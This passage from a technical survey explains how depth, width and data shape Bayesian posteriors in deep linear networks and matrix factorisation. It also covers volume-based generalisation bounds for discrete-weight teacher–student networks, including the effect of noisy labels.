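The theorem applies when n, n₀, M and L all tend to infinity, with n/n₀ approaching a constant below 1, Ln/M approaching λ, and n/M and L/M approaching zero. The length of θ* must also converge to a constant. Under these conditions, the predictions have a Gaussian distribution.

Hanin and Zlokapa explain λ by counting degrees of freedom. A product of L random matrices of width M shrinks most directions almost to nothing and leaves roughly M/L of them at a noticeable size. The prior therefore has about M/L degrees of freedom and the data have n, and λ is the ratio of the second to the first, nL/M. They call this heuristic because the known theorem about such products does not describe the largest directions precisely enough.

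### A worked example with ν = 4

The table gives the results for different depths, with 1,000 training examples, hidden layers of width 10,000, and ν = 4. An "unseen prediction" is the output for an input perpendicular to all the training inputs, scaled to have a prior variance of 1.

| Hidden layers | λ | Variance of an unseen prediction | KL of that prediction, posterior to prior (nats) | Average squared output weight (prior = 1) |
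|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | n/a |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.55 | 0.64 | 1.013 |
| limit | ∞ | 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

With ten hidden layers, the prior has about 1,000 degrees of freedom, as many as there are examples, and the variance lies between the prior value of 1 and the data's value of 4. With 100 layers, the prior has only about 100 degrees of freedom, and the data largely determine the variance. For large λ, t is close to (ln ν)/λ, so the gap between the variance and 4 shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ.

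The theorem describes a limit but is already accurate at these sizes. For ten layers it gives 2.22, while Hanin and Zlokapa's separate formula for a fixed number of layers, with n/M = 0.1, gives 2.20.

If the targets are weaker than the prior predicts, the variance falls. For ν = 0.25 and λ = 1, the variance is 0.57, and it approaches 0.25 as λ grows. At ν = 1, the prior has the right scale, and depth has no effect.

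The factors Q give the last column of the table. Hanin and Zlokapa describe only the predictions and leave the posterior over the weights to future work, but one of the factors is the average squared output weight, with each weight measured in prior standard deviations. In the posterior all L factors are equal, so each contributes only the L-th root of the total change in variance. That is a factor of 1.08 with ten layers and 1.013 with 100 layers.

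Individual weights in the hidden layers change even less. The average squared length increases by the same amount in every layer, according to the balance rule for layers of a scalable network. With ten hidden layers, the increase is about 820. It is spread over 10,000 weights in the output layer, but over 100 million between two hidden layers. Making the network deeper therefore moves the sizes of individual weights closer to the prior, even though it moves the predictions further from it.

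### Why the order of limits matters

If the width goes to infinity first, with the depth and the training set fixed, λ tends to zero and the variance in unseen directions returns to its prior value of 1. Increasing the depth afterwards makes no difference, because q is no longer random in the infinitely wide network. But if depth, width and data grow in proportion to one another, L/M stays fixed while n grows, so λ tends to infinity. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that the variance factor then equals ν for any ratios L/M and n/M.

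A real network is finite, so neither limit automatically describes it. With ten layers and 1,000 examples, increasing the width from 10,000 to a million reduces λ to 0.01 and the variance factor from 2.2 to 1.03. Increasing the training set to 100,000 examples as well, with more than 100,000 inputs, brings the factor back to 2.2. A network is therefore "very wide" only if its width is large compared with the product of its depth and the number of examples. A width many times larger than either one may still be too small.

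The prior over functions depends on the order too. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), which includes the linear case, shows that a network's output at one input is Gaussian when the width grows at fixed depth. When depth grows in proportion to width, the output is a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal variable, which corresponds to the random scale √q.

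### What the evidence says about depth

Hanin and Zlokapa also use the evidence to compare architectures. With exact fitting, the evidence is the prior probability density of the training targets. They prove that its logarithm rises with λ at a rate of nt²/4, so depth never lowers it in this regime. In the example, ten hidden layers raise the log evidence by 0.54 nats per training example over a network without hidden layers, or about 540 nats in total. The gain is 0.76 nats per training example with 100 layers and approaches 0.81 as depth increases.

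The whole gain comes from the scale. A network without hidden layers has a fixed prior variance, which makes targets with ν = 4 improbable. The random factor q gives a deep network a range of scales, including some that suit the targets. Multiplying the prior variance of the shallow network's weights by 4 would give the same benefit without depth. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that every architecture has the same posterior predictions once its prior variance maximises the evidence. They argue for depth on the grounds that the deep network reaches this posterior with a prior chosen before seeing the data.

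That advantage requires the prior variance of the weights to be almost exactly right, because small errors in each layer's variance multiply across layers. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) had earlier solved the case of fixed depth with width proportional to the number of examples, and then studied the effect of increasing depth. For n/M = 0.1 and ν = 4, their formulas imply that a weight variance 5 per cent too large raises the infinite-depth variance factor from 4 to 7.6, while one 5 per cent too small lowers it to 2.6. If the weight variance is 12 per cent too large, the factor grows without limit.

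Higher evidence does not guarantee better predictions either. The average prediction is θ*·x at every depth, so averaging many posterior draws gives the same answer regardless of depth. For a single draw, the expected squared error is the average prediction's squared error plus the variance. When ν exceeds 1, greater depth increases the variance and therefore the error, even as the evidence rises. When ν is below 1, greater depth improves both the error and the evidence. Li and Sompolinsky likewise found that the error rises or falls steadily with depth, depending on the strength of the targets.

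Noise in the labels can also inflate ν, because a posterior that fits the targets exactly must fit the noise too. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the true signal has variance 1, and there are half as many examples as inputs. Noise of variance 1.5 then raises ν from 1 to 4. In a very deep network, the variance in unseen directions would be 4, although the true signal's variance there is only 1.

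### Several outputs and noisy targets

Some of the restrictions can be removed. Bassetti and colleagues allow noise in the targets and give exact formulas for linear networks with several outputs and for linear convolutional networks. As in the proportional limit, matrices replace the single scale factors, so with several outputs, the training targets for one output can affect predictions of another in unseen directions. In both cases the posterior over predictions is a mixture of Gaussians, as it is for one output.

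The requirement that n be smaller than n₀ is harder to remove. If there are as many independent training inputs as input dimensions, no unseen directions remain, so at most one θ fits the data, and every linear network that fits makes the same predictions whatever its depth. Ordinary data sets often violate this requirement. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each.

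### Nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, depth creates a difficulty even before conditioning. A tanh unit shrinks its signal slightly, and over very many layers the signal vanishes. Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, therefore use a "shaped" activation, which becomes closer to linear as the network gets deeper:

φ(z) = z + ψz³/(3L).

Each layer is almost linear, but the combined effect of L layers does not vanish. The constant ψ sets its strength. The derivation is at a physicist's level of rigour and assumes n < n₀.

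When the width M is far larger than the depth L times the number of training examples n, the network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel that depends on ψ. The first correction is again proportional to Ln/M for most of the data models studied. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the corrected posterior is that of a deep linear network whose inputs have passed through a fixed transformation. If the inputs are strongly correlated, the correction also shifts the average prediction, which does not happen in linear networks that fit the data exactly.

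In a model where the variance of the inputs falls off as a power law across directions, however, depth raises the evidence only if the fall-off is not too steep and the targets depend on directions in which the inputs vary strongly. For linear networks in the same model, this benefit persists with a small amount of label noise, and greater effective depth improves both the evidence and the error on new data. This is consistent with the example above, since targets along directions in which the inputs vary strongly have a small ν.

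Hanin and Jiang made the nonlinear theory rigorous and extended it to other smooth activations and to shaped versions of ReLU. They treat the kernel as a random process, with depth as time. To first order in λ, the change in log evidence is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the deep linear network and is never negative. The second comes from the kernel of an infinitely wide nonlinear network and can be negative.

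The two terms compete in ReLU networks. ReLU units make the outputs for different inputs more similar, so a deeper network gives more prior probability to targets that share a sign. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular with squared length n₀ and the fit is exact. If half the targets are +1 and half are −1, then ν = 1, the linear term is zero, and depth lowers the evidence. Depth raises the evidence if all the targets are +1 instead.

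These nonlinear results are first-order approximations, and the linear case shows how accurate they are. To first order, the variance factor in unseen directions is 1 + (ν − 1)λ. For ν = 4 and λ = 0.1, this gives 1.3, close to the 1.25 from the full theorem. For the same ν and λ = 1, it gives 4 instead of 2.2, so the approximation is too inaccurate to use for networks in which the data and the prior have equal influence. Hanin and Jiang also take the limits of large depth and width before the limit of many examples. Earlier work suggests that the order of these limits doesn't matter, but Hanin and Jiang do not prove it.

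Li and Sompolinsky proposed a heuristic version of their linear theory for ordinary ReLU networks of fixed depth. In simulations, it predicted the behaviour of networks with a few layers well if the layers were not too narrow. None of these results covers gradient descent, which Hanin and Zlokapa left to later work. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) have since worked out the dynamics of gradient descent for linear networks of any depth in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*.

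## Matrix factorisation under random sampling

In a deep linear network with one output, fitting the training data narrows or widens the spread of predictions in unseen directions but leaves their average at zero. With several outputs, the network computes a matrix instead of a vector, and the data can also shift the average of an unmeasured quantity. Width and depth have opposite effects on whether this happens. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved this for matrix factorisation, a standard test case in neural network theory, and compared Guess and Check with gradient descent.

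### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from a small number of linear measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W*, with known coefficients. The simplest measurement is the value of a single entry.

This is possible with few measurements only if W* has some structure, which here is low rank. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so all its rows are proportional to one another. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 199 numbers are enough to specify it if its rank is one.

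The learner writes its estimate as a product of weight matrices,

W = W_{L+1} ⋯ W₂W₁,

with L hidden layers of width M. The training loss is the average squared error on the measurements. If M is at least as large as the smaller side of W*, the product can equal any matrix of the right shape, so many wrong matrices also fit the training data perfectly. Generalising means predicting measurements perpendicular to the training ones, such as entries that were never read off. Guess and Check keeps a draw if its training loss is below a threshold.

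### Increasing the width

Alexander and colleagues prove that generalisation under Guess and Check gets worse as the width grows. In the infinite-width limit, a draw that fits the measurements predicts the unmeasured part of the matrix no better than a draw made without using them.

The reason is the Gaussian process limit. With linear units and a suitable scale, the entries of a very wide product are almost independent standard normal variables. Perpendicular measurements of such a matrix are independent, so conditioning on some of them leaves the others at their prior. If a unit-length measurement perpendicular to the observed ones has true value b, a posterior draw has an expected squared error of b² + 1, compared with b² for the zero matrix. Staying close to the prior in function space therefore means failing to learn, even though every draw fits the training data.

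A finite network requires one more step, because its entries are only nearly independent. Let δ be the total variation distance between the product and a Gaussian matrix, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If Z is the probability that a draw fits, then

P(generalises well | fits) ≤ P(a Gaussian matrix generalises well) + 2δ/Z.

*The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian* (Li and Woodruff, 2021) shows that δ is at most a constant times L√(pq/M) for a p × q matrix and L hidden layers of equal width M. With the depth, the measurements and the loss threshold fixed, Z approaches a positive constant as M grows, so any advantage over chance shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√M.

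Li and Woodruff also prove a converse. For an m × m matrix and a fixed number of layers, the product is clearly distinguishable from a Gaussian matrix if the width is below a certain constant times m². A factorisation of a 100 × 100 matrix therefore counts as very wide only if its width is at least comparable to 10,000, the number of entries. Below that width the entries are detectably dependent, but the dependence may still be too weak to help much with prediction.

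### One missing entry

Suppose W* is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so its rank is one, and we observe every entry except the one at the bottom right. Any rank-one matrix that matches the observed entries must also have a 1 there, because its second row must be a multiple of its first.

In a network with one hidden layer of M linear units, each entry of W is the dot product of a row of the outer weight matrix and a column of the inner one, divided by √M. If W is 2×2 and both entries in its first column are large, both outer rows point roughly along the first inner column, and so probably roughly along each other. A large entry at the top right then makes a large entry at the bottom right more likely. Li and Woodruff describe this dependence to explain why the entries of a product are hard to treat separately.

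For observed entries W₁₁ = x, W₁₂ = y and W₂₁ = z, Bayes' rule gives

mean of W₂₂ = average of xyz / (x² + M S T),

where S is the squared length of the first outer row divided by M. T is the same quantity for the part of the second row perpendicular to the first. The average is over the posterior of the outer weights. With one hidden unit, T is zero and the formula gives yz/x, which is the rank-one answer. In a wide layer S and T are both close to 1, so the mean is roughly xyz/M.

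When all three observed entries equal 1, the posterior mean of the missing entry is 1 with one hidden unit, 0.64 with two, 0.13 with ten and about 0.01 with a hundred. Two units can represent every 2 × 2 matrix, yet the posterior is still biased towards the correct value, 1. This bias almost disappears at a hundred units.

The joint posterior is still far from the prior in the wide limit. If Guess and Check accepts draws whose three observed entries each lie within 0.1 of 1, the acceptance probability Z is about 0.00011 and the KL divergence from posterior to prior is 9.1 nats. All of this divergence comes from the observed entries. Guess and Check needs about 8,800 draws on average for each acceptance, and would need about 14 trillion with ten observed entries.

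### Increasing the depth

Alexander and colleagues also prove that generalisation under Guess and Check improves as depth increases. The singular values of the product explain why. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero.

Multiplying many random matrices makes these factors very unequal. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (2020) considers the product of N square Gaussian matrices of size M and shows that its singular values, each raised to the power 2/N, spread evenly between 0 and 1 as N and M grow. The i-th largest singular value is then near (1 − i/M)^(N/2), so each of the largest singular values is about exp(−N/(2M)) times the one before. With ten matrices of width 100, the second singular value is only 5 per cent smaller than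 the first. With 1,000 matrices of the same width, it is less than 1 per cent of the first, and the product is nearly rank one.

Width and depth thus have opposite effects, and the net effect depends on the ratio of depth to width. The same ratio determined the prior's number of degrees of freedom in Hanin and Zlokapa's account of effective posterior depth.

The missing entry can be written exactly as

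W₂₂ = (W₁₂W₂₁ + det W) / W₁₁,

where the determinant, det W, equals the product of the two singular values, up to sign. If the observed entries are all 1, the error in the missing entry is just the determinant. For hidden layers of width 2, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one typically halves with each additional matrix. If we choose the weight variance so that the larger singular value stays steady, the determinant of a product of ten matrices is typically a few thousandths or less, although it varies widely between draws. Three observed entries then nearly fix the fourth.

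This argument, too, must still hold after conditioning, which can multiply a probability by up to 1/Z. The chance of a second large singular value must therefore fall faster with depth than the chance of fitting the data. This is true for the weight variance chosen above. As depth grows, the larger singular value spreads over a wider range of scales, so the probability that it fits the targets falls roughly like 1/√N, while the probability that the smaller one exceeds a given size falls exponentially.

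Being nearly rank one isn't enough if the measurements miss part of the matrix. The depth theorem therefore assumes that they satisfy a restricted isometry property, which means that they approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix:

(1 − c)‖X‖² ≤ average squared measurement of X ≤ (1 + c)‖X‖²,

for some c below 1, with the measurements suitably scaled. If W and W* both have rank one, their difference X has rank at most two. A training loss of ε then forces ‖W − W*‖² to be at most ε/(1 − c), so fitting the measurements means recovering the whole matrix. For a product that is only nearly rank one, the leftover singular values add a small error.

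Measuring single entries violates this assumption. A matrix that is zero everywhere except at the missing entry has rank one, and every measurement of it is zero. The 2 × 2 example works because its observed entries are all far from zero. If W₁₁ were zero, yz/x would be undefined and the other entries would not determine the missing one. Alexander and colleagues test single-entry measurements in experiments instead.

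### Gradient descent from small weights

For the wide case, Alexander and colleagues pair their theorem with a guarantee that gradient descent generalises well. To their knowledge, this is the first setting in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

The 2 × 2 example shows how gradient descent can find the missing entry. Suppose all the weights start at about 0.001. The product is then practically zero, so the errors on the observed entries are all about 1. The missing entry doesn't affect the loss, so it counts as a zero in the matrix of errors, which has singular values of 1.62 and 0.62. The corresponding components of the weights grow at these rates. When the first component reaches about 1, the second is only about 0.014 and contributes roughly 0.0002 to the product. Gradient descent can then fit the three observed entries while keeping the product nearly rank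 one, which brings the missing entry close to 1.

The growth rates depend on the errors and not on the number of hidden units, so extra width does no harm as long as the initial weights are small enough.

The result depends on the size of the initial weights. If a very wide two-layer network starts from an ordinary draw of the prior, each layer's weights barely change during training. The product then moves in proportion to the errors on the observed entries, and the missing entry stays at its random initial value. Gradient descent then fails in the same way as Guess and Check. The comparison therefore tests gradient descent with a small initialisation, and its result does not extend to gradient descent in general.

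Smaller weights don't help Guess and Check at infinite width, where a smaller prior variance only moves the missing entry closer to zero. They can help if the prior shrinks as the layer widens. Under small-output scaling, conditioning on the three observed entries moves the missing one to about 0.28 at any large width. If the prior shrinks even faster, the missing entry moves towards 1, because the smallest weights that reproduce the three observed entries produce the rank-one matrix. These draws are too improbable under the prior to find by guessing, but they show that the failure of wide networks depends on the prior's scale as well as on sampling.

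### Nonlinear activations

Alexander and colleagues also consider factorisations with a nonlinear activation between the weight matrices. In their experiments, as in the theorems, Guess and Check gets worse with width and better with depth.

The kernel recursion for wide networks explains why some activations behave like linear units. Column j of W is the network's output when input j is 1 and all the others are 0, so different columns come from perpendicular inputs. If the activation is odd, like tanh, a very wide network without biases produces uncorrelated outputs for perpendicular inputs. The entries of W are then independent, as they are with linear units, so the measured entries carry no information about the rest.

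In a network with one wide layer of ReLU units, outputs for perpendicular inputs are correlated, so observing 1 at the bottom left moves the mean of the missing entry to 0.32. But this shift comes from the network's prior, under which outputs for different inputs tend to be alike, and has nothing to do with low rank. If the second column of W* were −1 instead of 1, the matrix would still have rank one and the missing entry would be −1. The network would still predict 0.32, because the outputs in the first row don't affect those in the second.

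### How image classification differs

Very wide networks generalise mainly through the kernel, which measures how similar a new input is to the training inputs. In the wide matrix factorisation with linear or tanh units, the kernel is zero between any two different columns, so conditioning on one column does not change the prediction for another. Photographs overlap heavily, so the kernel between a new image and the training images is far from zero, and conditioning on the training images changes the prediction. An infinitely wide classifier can therefore generalise without learning any new features, though how well depends on whether similar images tend to have the same label.

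The criterion for success is also stricter here than in image classification. A draw must predict numerical values along directions perpendicular to all the measurements, whereas a classifier only has to rank the right class first on images that resemble its training images. The target has low rank by design, and a wide Gaussian prior does not favour low rank. The theorem shows that the volume hypothesis can fail for wide networks, but not how often it fails on natural data.

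More data also helps random sampling less in matrix factorisation than in networks with binary weights. In the wide limit, Guess and Check can recover the matrix only if the measurements cover all of it, however low its rank. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds that in networks with binary weights, the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

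## Discrete-weight networks that fit a simple teacher

In matrix factorisation with Gaussian weights, a random draw has zero probability of equalling the target exactly. If each weight can take only finitely many values, the network has finitely many weight settings, and some of them may compute the target function exactly. Under a uniform prior, the volume of a set of settings is the fraction of all settings that it contains. As in the earlier teacher–student networks, a teacher labels the data and a student fits the labels. The probability p that a random student computes the teacher's function limits both the student's test error after fitting and the distance between posterior and prior.

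### Exhaustive learning

*Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) gave the earliest version of this argument. It showed that the average learning curve of a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data depends only on ρ(g), the distribution of true accuracy g under the prior. A function's true accuracy is the probability that it agrees with the target on a random new input.

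A function with accuracy g gets n independent examples right with probability gⁿ. If it does, it keeps all of its prior volume, and otherwise it loses all of it. Averaged over training sets, its remaining volume is therefore gⁿ times the original, and the distribution of accuracy after n examples is

ρₙ(g) = gⁿρ(g) / (sum of gⁿρ(g) over all g).

Suppose that one network in a million is perfect and the rest score 50 per cent. On average, each example rules out half of the remaining imperfect networks. After 10 examples, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against a remaining network being perfect. After 20 they are roughly even, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The average accuracy of the remaining networks is 50.05 per cent after 10 examples, 76 per cent after 20 and 99.95 per cent after 30.

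The formula is approximate because it divides the average remaining volume of a function by the average of Z, the total volume that fits the training set, whereas the exact posterior divides by each training set's own Z. In their textbook, Hertz, Krogh and Palmer expect the approximation to be good when n is small compared with the number of possible inputs, because Z then varies little between training sets.

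The approximate formula never overstates the average posterior probability of the target function. That posterior probability is p/Z, and the average of 1/Z is always at least 1 divided by the average of Z. In the example, all the 50 per cent networks might compute the same function. One mistake would then eliminate them all, and 20 examples would almost certainly leave only the perfect network.

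The shape of ρ near g = 1 determines how fast the error disappears. If there is a gap between perfect accuracy and the next best value, the average error eventually falls exponentially with n. If ρ is uniform between 0 and 1, the error is 1/(n + 2). A network with discrete weights always has a gap, although it may be too small to matter at realistic values of n. Schwartz and colleagues estimated ρ for small networks that had to decide whether a string of 9 to 11 bits contained two or more clumps of 1s. According to Hertz and colleagues, the predicted learning curves had the right shape, including the exponential approach to perfect accuracy, but numerical errors in ρ caused some quantitative differences.

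### A perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

A perceptron classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. If its N weights are all +1 or −1 and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, we can count the functions at each level of error. There are C(N, j) perceptrons that differ from the teacher in exactly j weights, and each has error

εⱼ = arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π.

The expected number of wrong perceptrons that fit n examples is the sum of C(N, j)(1 − εⱼ)ⁿ over j from 1 to N. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues prove that this sum approaches zero as N grows if there are more than 1.448 examples per weight. The teacher is then almost certainly the only perceptron that fits the data.

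For a perceptron chosen at random from those that fit the examples, a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics puts the transition at 1.245 examples per weight. Computer enumeration for up to 32 weights is consistent with this value. The exhaustive-learning approximation gives 1.448, so in this case it overestimates the number of examples needed.

### The teacher bound

For most networks nobody knows ρ(g), but a lower bound on p is enough to limit the error. The teacher's function fits every training set, so Z is always at least p. A function with error above ε fits n random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dividing the average volume of such functions by the smallest possible Z gives

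expected posterior probability of an error above ε ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

Unlike the exhaustive-learning formula, this bound needs no approximation when averaging, because it replaces Z with a constant. If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and we allow 5 per cent of the posterior to have error above ε, then ε is about 7 per cent with 1,000 examples and about 0.7 per cent with 10,000. At 1,000 examples, networks with errors above 10 per cent make up, on average, less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the fitting volume. The volume hypothesis is therefore a theorem for any target with a large enough p.

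Buzaglo and colleagues reach a similar bound by analyzing Guess and Check. The procedure takes 1/p draws on average to reach the teacher's function, so it in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn without looking at the data. The standard bound on the error of a fitting function chosen from a finite list is the logarithm of the list's length divided by n, which here is roughly ln(1/p)/n.

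Pakman and colleagues use the same account to argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias. Which networks generalise well depends on the target as well as the training set. p captures this dependence because it is the share of the prior that goes to that target.

The bound can be very loose. For a teacher perceptron with 100 weights of ±1, p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and with 200 examples the bound still allows an error rate of 30 per cent. But the probabilities that each of the other perceptrons fits all 200 examples add up to only about 0.0002, so a perceptron that fits them is almost certainly the teacher.

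### The cost of structure and the cost of noise

The inequality Z ≥ p also limits how far conditioning can move the weights from the prior. Since the KL divergence from posterior to prior is −log Z, a teacher guarantees that

KL(posterior to prior) ≤ log(1/p),

however many examples we add. (Buzaglo and colleagues rely on this inequality, although their paper prints it the wrong way round.) For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 69.3 nats.

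With random binary labels, −log Z has no such limit. The prior probability of the labels on n examples averages 2⁻ⁿ, so −log Z averages at least n log 2, which is 693 nats for 1,000 examples and 6,931 nats for 10,000.

Adding the examples one at a time shows where the difference comes from. Let eᵢ be the probability that a network drawn from the posterior after i − 1 examples gets example i wrong. Adding this example multiplies Z by 1 − eᵢ, so

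−log Z = sum of −log(1 − eᵢ) over the n examples.

An example that nearly all the fitting networks classify correctly adds almost nothing to −log p. Since −log(1 − e) is at least e, the eᵢ add up to at most −log p, which is 69.3 when p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A learner that predicts each new label with a fresh posterior draw therefore makes at most 69.3 mistakes on average, even over a million examples. If the labels are random, past examples don't help predict new ones, so each new example adds at least log 2 to −log p on average.

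True structure thus keeps the posterior close to the prior in large data sets, while noise moves it steadily away. In small data sets, structure can move the posterior further than noise does. Haussler and colleagues analyse rules that output 1 when every bit in some chosen subset of N bits is 1. If all subsets are equally likely, each rule on 1,000 bits has prior probability p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose the target always outputs 1, which corresponds to the empty subset. Each random example then rules out about half of the remaining bits, and 20 examples almost always leave only the target. Those 20 examples move the posterior 693 nats from the prior, compared with 14 nats at the coin-flip rate.

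### Narrow teachers and wide students

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that p can be far larger than 2 to the power of minus the number of weights, because a wide student can compute a narrow teacher's function in very many ways. If p shrank in proportion to that power, the teacher bound would be useless for large networks.

Their theorem concerns fully connected two-class networks in which every parameter takes one of at most Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher and the student have the same number of layers L, and the activation function outputs 0 for an input of 0. Each neuron has a bias and a scale factor that multiplies its summed input. If layer l has width dₗ in the student and d*ₗ in the teacher, and both receive the same inputs, then

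log(1/p) ≤ [sum over layers of (d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ)] × log Q.

The proof counts the parameters that must take particular values. A group of student neurons as wide as the teacher must have the teacher's weights, which accounts for the products d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁. Every student neuron must also have the right bias and scale factor, which accounts for 2dₗ. For a neuron that the teacher lacks, both must be zero, so it always outputs 0 and the weights into and out of it can take any value.

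Without scale factors, the construction needs more constraints, because all the weights from the extra neurons into the teacher's neurons must be zero. The bound becomes log Q times the sum of (d*ₗ dₗ₋₁ + d*ₗ) over the layers.

The table gives both bounds for a teacher with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output, when each parameter has four possible values.

| Width of the student's hidden layers | Student parameters | Bound on log₂(1/p), with scale factors | Bound on log₂(1/p), without scale factors |
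|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,500 | 15,900 | 20,400 |
| 500 | 302,500 | 19,100 | 61,200 |
| 5,000 | 25.5 million | 55,100 | 520,200 |

Increasing the student's width from 100 to 5,000 multiplies its parameter count by more than 1,200, while the bound grows by a factor of 3.5 with scale factors and 25 without them. The bound's weak dependence on width is therefore partly a result of the scale factors, though Buzaglo and colleagues point out that common methods such as batch normalisation also scale each neuron.

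These bounds also limit how far the posterior can move from the prior. With scale factors, the average divergence per parameter is at most 0.78 bits at width 100 and 0.0022 bits at width 5,000, out of a possible 2 bits. Unlike Hron and colleagues' theorem about single weights in very wide networks, which requires a fixed training set, these limits hold for any number of examples, provided a narrow teacher generates all the labels.

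With a fixed training set, however, the bound on log(1/p) keeps growing as the student widens, so the error guarantee eventually becomes useless. The theorem is therefore compatible with the failure of Guess and Check in very wide matrix factorisations, where the number of measurements stayed fixed.

A uniform prior over weights favours simple functions only if the weights are redundant, meaning that the architecture leaves many of them without effect when the function is simple. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of C random bits, where a reader ignores everything after the first "END". A program of 30 bits, including its "END", takes up at least 2⁻³⁰ of all strings, however large C is. If we instead choose uniformly among programs without unused bits, a short program is no more likely than a long one.

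It is hard to say how narrow the teachers of real data sets are. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the theorem to convolutional networks and calculate how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match ResNet-18's error of 30 per cent, the teacher would need an eighth of the student's channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. To match ResNet-50's error of 25 per cent, it would need a twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether networks this small can label ImageNet perfectly, and training might fail to find them even if they exist. The calculation also applies a theorem about two-class problems to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

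For continuous weights, the probability of matching the teacher on every possible input is usually zero. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues assume a margin instead of discrete weights, meaning that the training inputs lie at least a minimum angle away from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons switch. The student then only has to be close enough to the teacher to give the same training labels. For Gaussian inputs, the margins were close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

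### Random logic trees

Other models also have this redundancy. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues that simplicity bias is nearly universal in overparameterised models, because constructing a function at random differs from choosing one uniformly among all functions.

Choosing uniformly among all functions that fit the training examples makes learning impossible. A yes-or-no function of 30 bits has about a billion possible inputs, and 1,000 examples fix its value on only 1,000 of them. Hertz and colleagues calculate that more than 2 to the power of 10⁹ functions fit these examples. In a uniform draw from those functions, the output for each new input is equally likely to be yes or no.

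Berchenko instead builds functions from random trees of AND and OR gates, with each leaf holding one of v input variables or its negation. If the smallest tree for the target has s gates, a large random tree computes the target with probability at least about (8v)⁻ˢ. This bound does not depend on the number of gates in the random tree, so unnecessary gates do not weaken it. Guess and Check over such trees generalises better than chance if s is below a constant times n/log v.

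As an illustration, Berchenko estimates that the target for a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels could need on the order of 350,000 gates, leaving out constants. Putting p = 6,272⁻ˢ into the teacher bound gives smaller but still large circuits, with about 58,000 gates for an accuracy above 60 per cent and about 12,000 for an accuracy above 90 per cent.

A bias towards simple functions can also be harmful. Berchenko shows that a random ReLU network of fixed width without bias terms computes the zero function with a probability that approaches 1 as its depth grows. Every unit in a layer may output zero, and then all later layers output zero. For any other target, p therefore tends to zero with depth.

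### Noisy labels

Real labels contain mistakes, and a network that fits every label must reproduce them. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extends the teacher argument to noisy labels. Its networks have weights of 0 or 1, scale factors of −1, 0 or 1, and units that output 0 or 1. A teacher labels the inputs, and noise flips each label with probability η below one half.

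They construct a student from two smaller networks, one that computes the teacher's function and another that outputs 1 exactly on the training examples with flipped labels. Two extra layers combine the outputs. Storing which of n labels are flipped takes about nH(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

Harel and colleagues show that the second network needs only slightly more than this number of binary weights. Therefore −log Z is at most nH(η) bits plus terms that are small compared with n. If the flips are independent of the inputs, the average of −log Z is also at least nH(η) bits, because no prior can assign the labels a higher average log probability than the process that generates them. Noise thus adds H(η) bits per example to −log Z, rising from zero for clean labels to one bit for random ones.

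| Share of flipped labels | Cost per example (nats) | Disagreement with the teacher on new inputs | Error on new noisy labels | Upper bound on that error if flips depend on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 25% | 0.56 | 25% | 37.5% | 43% |

When labels are flipped independently, Harel and colleagues prove that the expected error on new noisy labels approaches 2η(1 − η), the probability that two independently noisy copies of a label differ. They call this overfitting "tempered" because the network is worse than the teacher but much better than guessing.

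The decomposition of −log Z into single examples explains this error rate. −log Z can grow by as little as H(η) per example only if posterior draws predict new labels with nearly the correct probabilities. With 10 per cent noise, about 90 per cent of the draws must give the teacher's label on a typical new input and 10 per cent the opposite one. A single draw's errors therefore resemble the label noise, and a majority vote over many draws would remove most of them.

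The theorem requires at least 16 layers, widths that grow faster than n^(3/4), and a number of neurons well below n. Such networks can still have far more weights than examples, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The result for input-dependent noise becomes much weaker when each weight can take more values. For 10 per cent noise, allowing four values instead of two raises the upper bound on the error from 28 to 48 per cent.

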